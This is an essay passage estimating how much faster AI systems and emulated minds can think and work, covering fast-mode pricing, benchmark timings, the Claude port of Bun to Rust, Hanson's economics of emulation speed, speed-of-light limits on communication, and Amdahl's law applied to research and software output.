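Customers can also pay to have the same model run faster. Anthropic's *Fast mode* offers up to 2.5 times the usual speed with no change in quality. In November 2026 it cost $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output on Claude Opus 5.5, and $16 and $80 on Claude Fable 5.2. The model writes faster, but Anthropic warns developers not to expect much change in the wait before the first token. If Opus 4.8 normally runs at about 60 tokens a second, fast mode would bring it to 150 at most.

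The extra charge was much higher at first. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, fast mode cost six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold speedup when it appeared in February 2026 on Claude Opus 4.6. A million tokens of fast output cost $150 then, almost four times the price on Opus 5.5 nine months later.

OpenAI charges more for faster responses and less for slower ones. Its *GPT-6 Astra* lists standard prices of $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, with fast mode at double those prices and a half-price option for customers who let their requests wait. For the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI promises speeds up to 2.5 times higher in *Fast mode for API Customers*, the same figure as Anthropic's. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs more, and one of the rates in OpenAI's *Flagship models* is $48 for input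 and $240 for output. For certain background requests, customers pay 30 per cent less than the standard rate if they can wait two hours and 40 per cent less if they can wait eight.

### Tokens and speech

People speak at about 150 words a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 200 tokens a minute, or 3.3 a second. Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras generates text about 300 times faster than people speak, an ordinary strong model at 60 tokens a second is 18 times faster, and the Taalas chip is about 5,000 times faster.

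But a model that writes 300 times faster than a person talks does not necessarily solve problems 300 times faster, because most strong models write out long reasoning before they answer. If a model needs ten times as many tokens as a person would for the same problem, Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras would be 30 times as fast as a person, and an ordinary strong model just under twice as fast. At 30 times human speed, the year-long research project would take 12 days if it were all thinking.

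The ratio of ten reasoning tokens to each answer token is an assumption, but a published test suggests that it is plausible. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K2.6 a 10,000-token request and asked for a 500-token answer. The whole response took 5.6 seconds on Cerebras hardware. Writing the answer took about half a second, and the rest went on reading the request and reasoning. The model could write about 5,000 tokens in five seconds, so it may have written up to ten tokens of reasoning for each token of the answer.

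A person who says 375 words has usually thought more than those words express, and nobody knows how to count the extra thoughts in tokens. The speedup also depends on which human activity we compare the model with. Someone typing at 40 words a minute produces less than one token a second, so the same model is about 1,100 times faster.

### Timing the whole task

Clock time avoids the problem of counting thoughts. The model's finishing time includes its reasoning, its mistakes and whatever it had to wait for.

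A person who read the 7,500-word request in the Kimi K2.6 test at 240 words a minute and dictated a 375-word answer would need about 34 minutes, with no pauses for thought. The Cerebras system was about 360 times faster. The same model on Moonshot's own service took 163.7 seconds, so it was only 12 times faster than the person. But nobody timed a person on this task or compared the quality of the answers, so these ratios are guesses at what a proper trial would find.

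METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a well-known measure for new models called the "time horizon", which describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do rather than its speed. A model with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people 16 hours, but the model itself may take twenty minutes or two days. When horizons double, models can do longer tasks, but they don't necessarily work any faster.

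METR also compared AI agents with 61 human experts under equal time limits in *RE-Bench* (2024), using seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. When each had a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than a person, but their scores improved less with extra time.

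Those models are now two years old, and we can infer little about current ones from their scores. The pattern still matters for anyone who wants a single speedup factor, because the speedup depended on how good the solution had to be. The agents were many times faster than people at reaching a mediocre solution. No speedup can be calculated for the best solutions that the experts eventually reached, because the agents had not matched them when the time ran out.

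### The Bun port

For a much larger job from 2026, we have a measured time for the AI system but only an estimate for people. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had 535,496 lines of code without comments. The copies took 11 days to produce a version that passed every test on six platforms. Sumner, who created Bun, thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

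By that estimate the port was 33 times faster in clock time. Sumner works for Anthropic and used an unreleased Anthropic model. Nobody did the port by hand for comparison, and he says the team would never have spent a year doing so. The port's quality is easier to check than the speedup. The team didn't skip or delete any tests, and the suite makes over a million separate checks. The tests still missed 19 known faults that the port introduced, all of which the team has fixed.

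Many copies of Claude working in parallel, rather than one fast mind, did the work of those 11 days. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, up to four at a time, each with 16 copies. Some copies wrote code, others looked for errors, and others applied the corrections. At the peak, the 64 copies together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, an average of about one line every three seconds per copy.

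Sumner's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the speedup came from each copy's speed and how much from running many copies at once. Three engineers working for a year is three person-years, about 100 times the 11 days the copies took. The copies wrote 690 million tokens. The unreleased model's speed isn't public, but if each copy wrote 60 tokens a second, like the strong models in the table, a single copy writing nonstop would have needed 133 days. Running many copies at once would therefore account for a factor of about 12.

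That leaves one copy about 8 times as fast as one engineer, in large part because the copy works nights and weekends. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year, and 133 days contain about 3,200 hours, so hour for hour, one copy was about twice as fast as one engineer. If the model wrote 150 tokens a second, it would be nearly five times as fast. The calculation depends heavily on Sumner's guess of three person-years and ignores the time a single copy would have spent waiting for tests to run, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

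Writing the code also took only a small part of the 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days, and Sumner says none of the code worked at that point. Most of the other nine days were spent getting it to compile and pass its tests. At 60 tokens a second, 64 copies writing constantly would have produced all 690 million tokens in a little over two days, so for most of the 11 days the copies were either waiting or not running. Some of the waiting was for a disk that a single slow search could freeze for minutes.

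Porting suits this kind of system unusually well. The old program specifies exactly what the new one should do, thousands of files can be divided among copies, and the tests show when the job is done. Anthropic reports that its developers moved ten code packages to new languages in one month, but those jobs were all ports too. The year-long research project has no such test suite. If one copy could do the project at the rate it did the port, about twice an engineer's speed, and worked day and night, it would finish in six weeks. To finish in 8.8 hours, it would have to work more than a hundred times faster.

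## Pricing speed, and allowing for the distance between minds

Even if hardware can run a mind 1,000 times faster than a person, someone has to pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic already charge about twice as much per token for language models that run up to 2.5 times faster. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) makes the fullest attempt to work out how much speed people would buy for emulations. He imagines a world in which emulations are cheap and do most of the work, and how fast they run depends on what speed costs to supply and what employers gain from it.

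### What a faster mind costs

Hanson expects the hourly cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed over a wide range of speeds. Brains work in parallel, so twice as much hardware should run the same brain about twice as fast. Suppose an emulation costs $1 an hour at human speed, so that a year of thinking costs $8,766. At 1,000 times human speed, it costs $1,000 an hour but does the same thinking in 8.8 hours, so an employer would pay nothing extra for the speed, provided that someone else can use the hardware afterwards. Idle time does become expensive, because an hour of waiting ties up hardware that costs $1,000 an hour.

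Hanson uses "top cheap" speed to mean the highest speed at which an emulation's cost is still nearly proportional to its speed, and he thinks it is at least a million times human speed. He gives two reasons in *Scales*, a chapter on the physics of emulations. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster. A neuron also takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest known circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program took 10,000 of those switching times to compute whether a neuron fires, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain.

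The second calculation uses record-breaking circuits. An ordinary 2 GHz chip has a cycle more than 300 times as long, so the same program would run a mind only 4,000 times faster than a brain. Hanson partly allows for this by saying that the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling cost too much for the fastest circuits to be worthwhile. Above the top cheap speed, each extra 1 per cent of speed adds more than 1 per cent to the cost, and the premium grows without limit as the mind approaches the fastest possible speed, perhaps a billion times human speed.

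### When cost rises faster than speed

The usual objection is that running a processor faster takes disproportionately more power. Near the top of a chip's range, the voltage has to rise with the clock rate, so doubling the clock rate can take eight times the power, or four times the energy for each calculation. This is why data centres often run chips below their maximum speed.

But faster clocks could supply only a small part of a large speedup. Some data-centre processors run at about 1.5 GHz, and enthusiasts with extreme cooling have pushed desktop chips to about 8 GHz, roughly five times as fast. Nearly all of a thousandfold speedup would have to come from more processors or purpose-built circuits. So the objection matters mainly at speeds where adding processors no longer helps. Hanson puts that point at a speedup of a million or more. The simulated square millimetre of cortex reached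 that limit at 22.7 times real time on programmable chips, though a whole brain would provide more work to divide among processors.

The cost of communication begins to matter earlier. If each machine exchanges signals only with its neighbours, a thousandfold speedup multiplies each machine's traffic by ten. Suppose network links make up 5 per cent of a machine's cost at human speed, and their cost rises in proportion to traffic. Each machine would then cost 45 per cent more, and the fast mind's hourly cost would be 1,450 times that of the slow one instead of 1,000 times. At a million times human speed, the traffic per machine rises a hundredfold and each machine costs about six times as much. That penalty is still fairly mild, but it would be severe if every machine needed signals from the whole brain.

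### How slow is worth going

At the other end of the range, slowing a mind down eventually stops saving money. A slow emulation needs less computing each hour, but it needs as much memory as a fast one to store the state of its brain:

cost per hour = speed × cost of computing at human speed + cost of memory

Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how Hanson used this to estimate the speed of the slowest emulations. If computing costs $10,000 an hour at human speed, and memory costs one cent an hour at any speed, then halving an emulation's speed from human speed saves almost half the bill. At a millionth of human speed, computing also costs one cent an hour, so halving the speed saves only a quarter of the bill. At a hundred-millionth, it saves half of one per cent. The slowest emulations should therefore run at about the speed where computing and memory cost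 the same.

Grace reports a range for this speed from one hundred-trillionth to one millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. A mind that had run at the middle speed since the beginning of the universe would have lived through a little over a year. Grace writes that "immortality looks a lot like dying", since if the civilisation supporting the mind lasted another thousand years, the mind would experience about three seconds of it.

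The range is very wide because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) starts from 10 to 100 terabytes of data at $30 a terabyte. Spread over five years, that is 0.7 to 7 cents an hour. One of its estimates of the computing cost is $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, which would put the cut-off between a twenty-millionth and a seventy-thousandth of human speed, much faster than Grace's middle figure. But its other estimates run from $3 to $1 trillion an hour. At $3 an hour, memory could become the larger cost once a mind slowed to about a fortieth of human speed.

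The memory figure is also uncertain, though less so. AI Impacts (2015) estimates 180 to 320 terabytes, at one byte per synapse, and Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* describes a Salk Institute study that raised the total to about a petabyte. A petabyte would raise the cut-off speed by a factor of 10 to 100. The calculation also assumes that computing and memory will keep getting cheaper at similar rates, as they had until then.

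The only cost of a completely paused mind is storage, which is $60 to $600 a year at AI Impacts' prices. A fast mind with nothing to do until tomorrow could therefore pause and let another mind use the processors until then.

Retired emulations are the most likely to run slowly. Hanson expects a mind to become less flexible with experience, as old software does, until after a few subjective centuries it can no longer compete with younger ones. It can then retire to a slower speed. In the proportional range this doesn't get it any more thinking for the same money, but it gives its savings time to grow. Suppose an emulation has saved enough for ten more months of life at 1,000 times human speed, or about seven hours of clock time. If it instead invests the money and earns the growth rate of an economy that doubles every month, it can live at ten times human speed indefinitely. The danger is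 that far more happens in the outside world during each subjective year of a slow mind's life, and Hanson notes that a retiree's lifespan depends on how long the civilisation around it stays stable.

### What employers would gain from speed

If a year of thinking costs the same at any speed in the proportional range, employers will choose speeds to suit the work. Seven considerations affect the choice.

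An emulation that controls machinery should react about as fast as the machinery can move. Human limbs take a fraction of a second to swing, about as long as human reactions take. Reacting faster might sometimes help, but would rarely be worth the cost. Smaller limbs swing faster, so a faster mind suits a smaller body. According to *Introduction*, the opening part of Hanson's book, a robot body that felt natural to a mind at 1,000 times human speed would be two millimetres tall.

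Emulations that often talk to each other will want to run at the same speed, and those that work with people will want to stay close to human speed. Hanson therefore expects speeds to cluster around a few standard values, each about eight times the one below. If one standard were 1,000 times human speed, the standards just below and above it would be about 125 and 8,000 times human speed. An emulation could still move to faster hardware for a meeting.

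Distance discourages speed, because a faster mind notices shorter delays when it talks to others.

Managers have more reason to run minds faster on long projects, especially when a competitor is working on the same thing or the economy is growing quickly. If the economy doubles every month, a year-long project finishes in an economy about 4,000 times as large as the one it started in. A manager can also speed up only the team that has fallen behind, so the others don't have to wait.

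In a negotiation, the faster side has more time to think about each reply. One side's gain is often the other's loss, but that doesn't make either side less willing to pay for speed. An organisation gains more from using a faster mind when the negotiation is more important, so leaders would tend to run faster than their subordinates.

Speed also lets one mind do work that several would otherwise have to coordinate. An employer with two closely connected tasks can assign them to two emulations that meet regularly, or give both to one emulation running twice as fast. The single emulation may be worse at one of the tasks and loses time switching between them, but it doesn't have to explain its work to a colleague. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast for this reason. He imagines a very fast individual, or a small team, spending a whole subjective lifetime on one software system.

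Finally, employers would want rest to go quickly. Hanson suggests that emulations might work 12 hours of each subjective day. At 1,000 times human speed, that is 43 seconds of work followed by 43 seconds of rest. If the emulation rests at 8,000 times human speed, it returns in about five seconds and covers the job 89 per cent of the time instead of half. Where cost is proportional to speed, the faster rest costs no more in total.

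Coordination is the main reason to pay for one mind at 1,000 times human speed when the same money would buy a thousand minds at human speed. The strength of that reason depends on the job. The Bun port was easy to divide among 64 copies of Claude because it had ready-made files and tests. A new design starts without them, so the case for a single fast mind is stronger there. Language models don't need rest, so rest is no reason to speed them up.

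### Why about 1,000

In *Variations*, a later chapter, Hanson expects the first emulations to run near human speed but soon shift to a much faster common speed. He estimates that most would then run at around 1,000 times human speed, in a range from 250 to 4,000 times. Retired emulations would run more slowly, and bosses would run faster.

The argument depends mainly on three assumptions. The economy doubles about every month. Workers want a career of about a century without having to retrain, so they must finish it before the economy changes too much. They also want to meet anyone in their city without a noticeable delay.

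The first two assumptions set a minimum speed. To fit a hundred-year career into one month, an emulation must run about 1,200 times faster than a person. The maximum is about 1,000 times faster if emulations want to meet across a city about 15 kilometres wide. The two limits are close together, which helps explain how Hanson can give such a narrow range for a world so unlike the present one.

The monthly doubling is the weakest of the three. Hanson bases it on how quickly factories could reproduce their own mass and on how growth rates have risen from one era of history to the next. He doesn't think fast minds would contribute much to it. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, agrees that an economy of emulations would grow much faster than today's, but takes this to mean "a few extra percentage-points of growth per year". The world economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. Five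 extra percentage points of growth would cut that to about seven and a half, and an emulation running at only 13 times human speed could fit a century-long career into that time.

The size of the city would still set the same maximum speed. If Caplan is right about growth, speeds from about 13 to 1,000 times human speed would satisfy the other two assumptions, and Hanson's typical speed would be near the top of that range. The maximum may also fall over time. Hanson expects cities to spread as the economy grows, and in a city twice as wide, minds would have to run at half the speed to meet across it as easily.

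### How close fast minds have to be

A person takes about 0.1 seconds to react to something, so a reply that comes back within that time seems immediate. For a mind at 1,000 times human speed, the same interval lasts 0.1 milliseconds. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, and a signal has to go there and back, so the two minds can be at most 15 kilometres apart:

greatest distance = speed of light × 0.1 seconds ÷ (2 × speedup factor)

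The last column of the table shows how long the wait for a reply would seem to each mind if the mind at the other end answered at once. It assumes a round-trip delay of 0.25 seconds, which is typical between distant parts of the world on present networks.

| Speedup factor | Greatest distance for talk without noticeable delay | Wait for a reply from the far side of the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
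| 1 | 15,000 km | 0.25 seconds |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 4 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1.5 km | 42 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | 2.9 days |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.5 cm | 8 years |

The distances in the middle column are best cases. Optical fibre cuts 15 kilometres to about 10, and *Communication Costs in Real-world Networks* (2013) found that real networks rarely come close to the speed-of-light limit, even within a data centre. For minds running at 1,000 times human speed, a single hop on the LineShine supercomputer takes a hundredth of the time allowed for a reply. At a million times human speed, the same hop takes ten times the allowed time, so two such minds could hardly talk without delay over a conventional network, even in the same room.

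A tenth of a second is a strict standard. In an article that Hanson quotes and criticises in *Henson On Ems*, the engineer and futurist Keith Henson allows two subjective seconds for a reply, as on a poor telephone line. Minds running at a million times human speed could then be up to 300 metres apart. Henson arranges about 28 million of them, each a cube 10 centimetres wide, in a single layer over a sphere so that water can cool them. With the 15-metre limit set by a tenth of a second, the same arrangement would hold about 70,000.

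Heat may limit such a community more than distance does. Henson gives each mind 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the power of a brain, to think a million times faster. His hardware would have to use only a thousandth of the energy a brain uses for the same thinking. If it were only as efficient as a brain, each of the 28 million minds would need 20 megawatts, and together they would use well over twenty times as much power as humanity does now.

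### Would fast minds split into separate cultures?

Henson concludes that very fast minds would break up into many small cultures, much as the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed. The argument can be made more general by comparing how long messages take to arrive with how quickly people have new thoughts. For most of history, news could take months to cross a continent. People in each place changed their words and customs faster than the changes could travel, so dialects became languages. Over five or six thousand years, one language developed into many, including Hindi and Portuguese. The telegraph and its successors cut the delay to a fraction of a second, and cultures began to converge.

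Speeding up minds reverses this. A mind running at a million times human speed waits about three days of its own time for a reply from across the world, which puts it roughly back in the age before the telegraph. A connection that carries a gigabit per clock second carries only a kilobit per subjective second. Such a mind lives through six thousand subjective years in a little over two days, so two groups of them on different continents could grow apart over a weekend as much as the speakers of Hindi and Portuguese have over six thousand years. Any worldwide government or market of such minds would face the same delays.

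Hanson doubts that delay matters this much. People kept large cultures together when messages took weeks, and they have many separate cultures today although almost everyone can talk without delay. The size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. He accepts that fast minds might have some unit of organisation about as large as the distance over which they can easily talk, but expects them to deal with each other over longer distances too. He also rejects Henson's argument that minds would reach such speeds by competing to seem clever and attractive. A mind at a million times human speed costs a million times as much to run, and few could afford that to impress anyone.

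The figures support Hanson up to about a million times human speed. At that speed, a mind would experience a three-day wait for a reply from anywhere in the world, which is faster than any ancient empire's post. At a billion times human speed, the wait would be eight years, making the comparison with scattered prehistoric peoples plausible, but a mind that fast may be impossible to build.

The argument also fails to distinguish latency from bandwidth. Shared books, laws and recordings can hold a culture together, and sharing them takes bandwidth but not quick replies. Engineers can add bandwidth by laying more cable, but they can't reduce latency below the limit set by the speed of light. A fast mind could keep a local copy of everything it might want to read and wait only for what is new. It could also send a copy of itself to talk to people elsewhere. A mind stored in 100 terabytes would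 take about ten seconds to cross a link that carried ten terabytes a second. Ten seconds is just under three subjective hours at 1,000 times human speed, and nearly four months at a million times. Cost may still be a problem, because Hanson expects communication to become more expensive relative to computing and memory.

Fast minds can also deal with delay by waiting or slowing down. If two minds on opposite sides of the world ran at eight times human speed during a conversation, each reply would take two subjective seconds to arrive, which is Henson's limit. One subjective hour of talk would take seven and a half minutes of clock time. Neighbours who stayed at 1,000 times human speed would live through more than five days in that time, which is inconvenient but manageable. Neighbours at a million times human speed would live through 14 years, so slowing down would leave anyone who has to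 keep up with rivals far behind.

Speed alone doesn't establish the argument's further step, that very fast minds would be too impatient for anything slow, such as travelling to other stars. How much a mind cares about next year may depend more on how long it expects to last and how far ahead it can plan than on how many thoughts it has in the meantime. If a mind thinks a million times faster and also lives for a million times as many subjective years, a voyage takes up the same share of its life. A digital mind that isn't copied from a brain might not get bored, and one that is copied could pause until the ship arrived.

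This reply is weaker than it looks for emulations that keep running. If Hanson is right that they lose their flexibility after a few subjective centuries, one that runs at a million times human speed will reach that point in a few real hours. It could stay flexible through a voyage only by pausing or slowing down, and it would return to a world that had changed in the meantime.

Distance would hardly slow the year-long research project at 1,000 times human speed. If the mind sent 500 questions, one after another, to equally fast colleagues on the other side of the world, the signals would spend about two minutes of the project's 8.8 hours in transit. Waiting for a colleague who thinks at human speed would delay the project far more.

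## Allowing for the work that faster thinking cannot shorten

Suppose 60 per cent of the year-long research project is thinking, and 40 per cent is running experiments and waiting for people. A digital mind at 1,000 times human speed gets through the 219 days of thinking in a little over five hours. The other 146 days take as long as they did before, so the whole project goes only 2.5 times faster.

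This is an application of Amdahl's law:

speedup of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. The formula is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) for improving single processors instead of adding more. The same law limits how far extra processors can speed up one mind, but in this section the part that does not get faster lies outside the mind.

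| Share of the project that is thinking | Whole speedup if thinking is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster | Clock time for the project at 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 146 days |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 37 days |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 | 4 days |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | 17.5 hours |

If thinking takes up 60 per cent of a year-long project, doing it ten times faster cuts the project to 168 days, and doing it 1,000 times faster saves only another 22 days. For that 1,000-fold speedup to finish the whole project 500 times faster, everything except the thinking would have to take only 8.8 hours of the original year.

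The mind itself would experience a much longer delay. In subjective time, it would think for about seven months and wait for 400 years. If running it costs $1 an hour at human speed, the thinking would cost about $5,300, and keeping it running while it waits would cost $3.5 million. Its owner would pause it or give it something else to do.

### Estimating the share

One way to estimate *p* is to go through a record of a similar project and ask, for each stretch of time, whether the project would have ended sooner if the researcher had thought faster. This is tricky because people think while they wait. If a sample takes 30 days to grow and the researcher spends 20 of them reading, her diary shows 20 days of thinking. Reading faster would not make the sample grow faster, so all 30 days belong to the slow share.

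Much of the time spent waiting for people is spent waiting for them to think. Suppose this accounts for 15 of the 40 percentage points in the example. If equally fast minds replaced those people, *p* would rise to 75 per cent and the whole project would go four times faster. The value of one fast mind therefore depends on how many of the others involved are fast.

Small errors in *p* matter most when *p* is high. If the true share is 98 per cent instead of 99, the speedup falls from 91 to 48, whereas a drop from 60 per cent to 59 hardly changes the speedup. Anyone who predicts a very large speedup for a whole project therefore needs a very accurate estimate of the small share of the work that isn't thinking.

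A more serious mistake is to assume that a fast mind would work the way people do now. Researchers often run an experiment to save themselves a month of working out the answer. A mind that could do that month's thinking in 44 minutes would often skip the experiment and work out the answer instead.

Computer scientists had a similar argument about processors. Two decades after Amdahl's paper, Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* reported timings from a machine with 1,024 processors and concluded that Amdahl's assumptions did not suit such machines. People with a larger computer usually take on a larger problem instead of solving the old one sooner. By this measure, a fast mind that thinks for 60 per cent of a year does about 600 years of human work in that year, although it would finish a project of fixed size only 2.5 times as fast. The larger figure applies only if the project grows enough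 to fill that time with useful thinking, and it is far from clear that most projects could use that much more.

### Why sensing and acting stay slow

Faster sensors and machines can shorten some of the waiting, but only up to a point. Sandberg explains that a sensor that takes more samples per second receives less signal in each one. Suppose 10,000 photons a second reach one point in a camera. At ten samples a second, each sample has about 1,000 photons, and that number varies by chance by only about 3 per cent. A mind at 1,000 times human speed would need 10,000 samples a second to see ten per subjective second. Each sample would then have one photon on average, and more than a third would have none.

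The mind could add up a thousand samples to get a clear picture, but then it would receive new pictures no faster than a person does. Brighter light or a sensor that responds to a wider range of signals would help.

Large moving parts are slow because a command has to travel through them and because response time in many physical systems grows in proportion to size. If a robot arm one metre long takes half a second to reach for a flask, a mind at 1,000 times human speed waits more than eight subjective minutes. An arm two millimetres long might respond in one subjective second, but it could not lift the flask. Sandberg concludes that fast computation is more useful to small systems with strong signals than to large ones with weak and uncertain signals.

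Making the equipment smaller can't speed up some processes. The bacterium *E. coli* needs about 20 minutes to divide even in good conditions, which is two weeks for the mind in the example.

Thinking faster also doesn't make evidence arrive sooner. An airbag controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to inflate the bag. Dedicated electronics could do this in the early 1970s, and according to Sandberg, faster computing since then has mostly made the decision more sophisticated. A controller that decided much earlier would have less information and would sometimes inflate the bag when it shouldn't.

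Software testing has a similar limit. If a fault appears about once a month in normal use, one tester needs about a month to find it, however fast the programmer thinks. A thousand testers might find it within an hour, but they would still have to wait for a fault that appears only at the end of the tax year.

### A room where a year passes in a day

Gwern Branwen's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* discusses a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. Its door opens once a day, and a year passes inside between openings, so the people in it live 365 times faster than everyone else.

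Branwen argues that the room would be little use to people. They would still age a year for every year they spent in it, and nothing could go in or out until the door opened. They would have to bring all their food and hope that nobody needed a doctor. A researcher who needed one answer by email might have to wait months for it. A small group with no outsiders to criticise it could waste most of the year on a mistake. Someone could come out after a few weeks of outside time with a dozen doctorates, but she would have spent the best years of her life in something like a prison cell.

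A few people would pay to use the room anyway. A hedge fund could send in its analysts to get a year ahead of its rivals, and a merchant could age wine overnight. Google could send in its Android programmers and get a year's work back the next day. But Google would still have to test the new features in the real world, review them and deliver them to customers, so Branwen applies Amdahl's law to the room as well.

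He suspects that people who doubt the value of fast digital minds are imagining minds shut in a room like this. He gives four reasons why a digital mind would escape most of the drawbacks:

- It can communicate with the outside world. At 365 times human speed, a web page that loads in one second takes six minutes, but that is far better than waiting up to a year. The mind can work on something else in the meantime, or slow down to human speed.
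- It costs less to support, because it uses the power stations and chip factories that already exist. More minds can therefore run fast.
- It has the resources of the outside world and can do things that a person can't, such as copying itself.
- It doesn't age biologically, so it could earn the dozen doctorates without giving up its best decades.

Hanson expects emulations to lose their flexibility after a few subjective centuries. That would weaken the point about ageing, but it would still leave enough time for a dozen doctorates.

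Switching between tasks makes a fast mind much cheaper to use, but it doesn't make any one project finish sooner. In the example, each project needs only about five hours of the mind's attention in 146 days, so the mind could work on about 670 such projects at once and finish them all in that time, if someone could supply enough laboratories and colleagues.

The room has one advantage over a digital mind: it speeds up everything inside it. Branwen suggests using it to study ageing in primates, so that a 20-year study would take 20 days. A digital mind speeds up only its own thinking, so the same study would still take it 20 years.

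### Would faster researchers mean faster science?

Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a great deal more thinking would produce much less progress than people expect. He was replying to a scenario in which a million excellent AI researchers, all emulations running at a million times human speed, make three centuries of progress in a tenth of a second. He also predicted in the post that AI built by ordinary methods would take centuries to match people. That estimate now looks much too long, but his argument against the scenario doesn't depend on it.

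Hanson points out that most innovation comes from outside formal research and that advances in different fields help one another, so speeding up only the researchers in one field would not speed up much of what drives progress. Where people have measured it, progress has grown more like the square root of the number of researchers than in direct proportion to it. He adds that if progress were proportional to research effort, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster, and there is little sign of this in the data.

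If progress grows as the square root of research effort, 1,000 times the effort produces about 32 times the progress. Hanson expects faster researchers to run into diminishing returns too, but the measurements he cites track the number of researchers, not their speed. A thousand people working at the same time will often duplicate each other's work, while one person with a thousand times as long can use each result before starting on the next, so the square root may underestimate the value of speed. But fast researchers would also make the easiest discoveries first, and later ones would take more work.

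In another part of their online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds thinking 1,000 times faster would not necessarily produce technology 1,000 times faster. They compare the problem to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times faster.

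But they think fast minds would notice what was holding them up and work on that. Sometimes they could find the answer in observations that people had already made. They could replace a slow, reliable test with many quick, less reliable ones, or combine several tests and do the extra thinking needed to interpret the results. They could also design faster instruments. Instead of asking a laboratory to make one drug after another, they might ask it for a single bacterium with the genes to make all of them. If they had ten plausible guesses, they might build a device that worked whichever one was right, and skip the test.

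People already replace some testing with thinking when tests are expensive. Software engineers keep changing their programs and fixing what breaks, but engineers who build space probes put far more thought into getting the design right before launch.

Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples are weaker evidence that the savings would be large. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, and researchers mapped most of the genome in its last two years, using better methods and equipment. This supports the claim that better instruments can greatly speed up the slow part of a project. But the project still took 13 years, and nobody knows how much of that time researchers spent thinking.

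Their other main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. He completed it in November 1915, but it was not tested on new data until the solar eclipse of May 1919. They argue that the delay did not hold up science, because the theory already explained a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. That may be true of relativity, but other theories have looked good on existing data and then failed. In 1974, Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed an elegant theory that united three of the fundamental forces and predicted that protons would occasionally decay. Physicists built large detectors, looked for the decays through the 1980s, and did not find them at the predicted rate. More thinking about the data of 1974 would probably not have shown whether the theory was right.

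Amdahl's law can show how much fast minds would have to shorten the rest of the work. Once the thinking in the example takes only five hours, halving the other 146 days almost doubles the speed of the whole project. To finish it 100 times faster than a person, the mind would have to cut those 146 days to about three and a half, a roughly 43-fold reduction.

Hanson accepts part of the reply. He expects fields that depend only moderately on physical processes to spend more on them and lose only a little speed. The remaining disagreement is largely about how often thinking can replace an experiment, which must vary between fields. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, but Hanson thinks pure mathematics contributes only a small part of innovation. Testing whether a drug causes harm after five years takes five years, unless researchers know of an earlier sign that reliably predicts the harm.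 They usually need long trials to find out whether a sign is reliable.

### Evidence from software

Software should be one of the easier fields to speed up, since developers rarely have to wait for physical experiments. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed.

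The table gives the combined effect of adopting tools that complete lines of code as the developer types, agents that write code while the developer watches, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
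| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Developers made 180 per cent more commits but only 30 per cent more releases. The comparison is slightly unfair, because agents that work alone can't release software and the study counts their effect on releases as zero. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 140 per cent. Amdahl's law would give the same 30 per cent rise in releases if the tools had made about a quarter of a developer's work 17 times faster and left the rest unchanged. This is only a rough comparison, since agents tend to write wordier code than people do.

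Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work people still have to do at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They fitted a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input can make up for too little of the other. If it were one or more, unlimited code could raise output without limit, but they estimate it at 0.25. With their fitted values and the same amount of human effort, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59 per cent, and releases, four stages further on, by about 9 per cent. They describe the model as highly stylised, so these figures are only a guide to how quickly the gains shrink.

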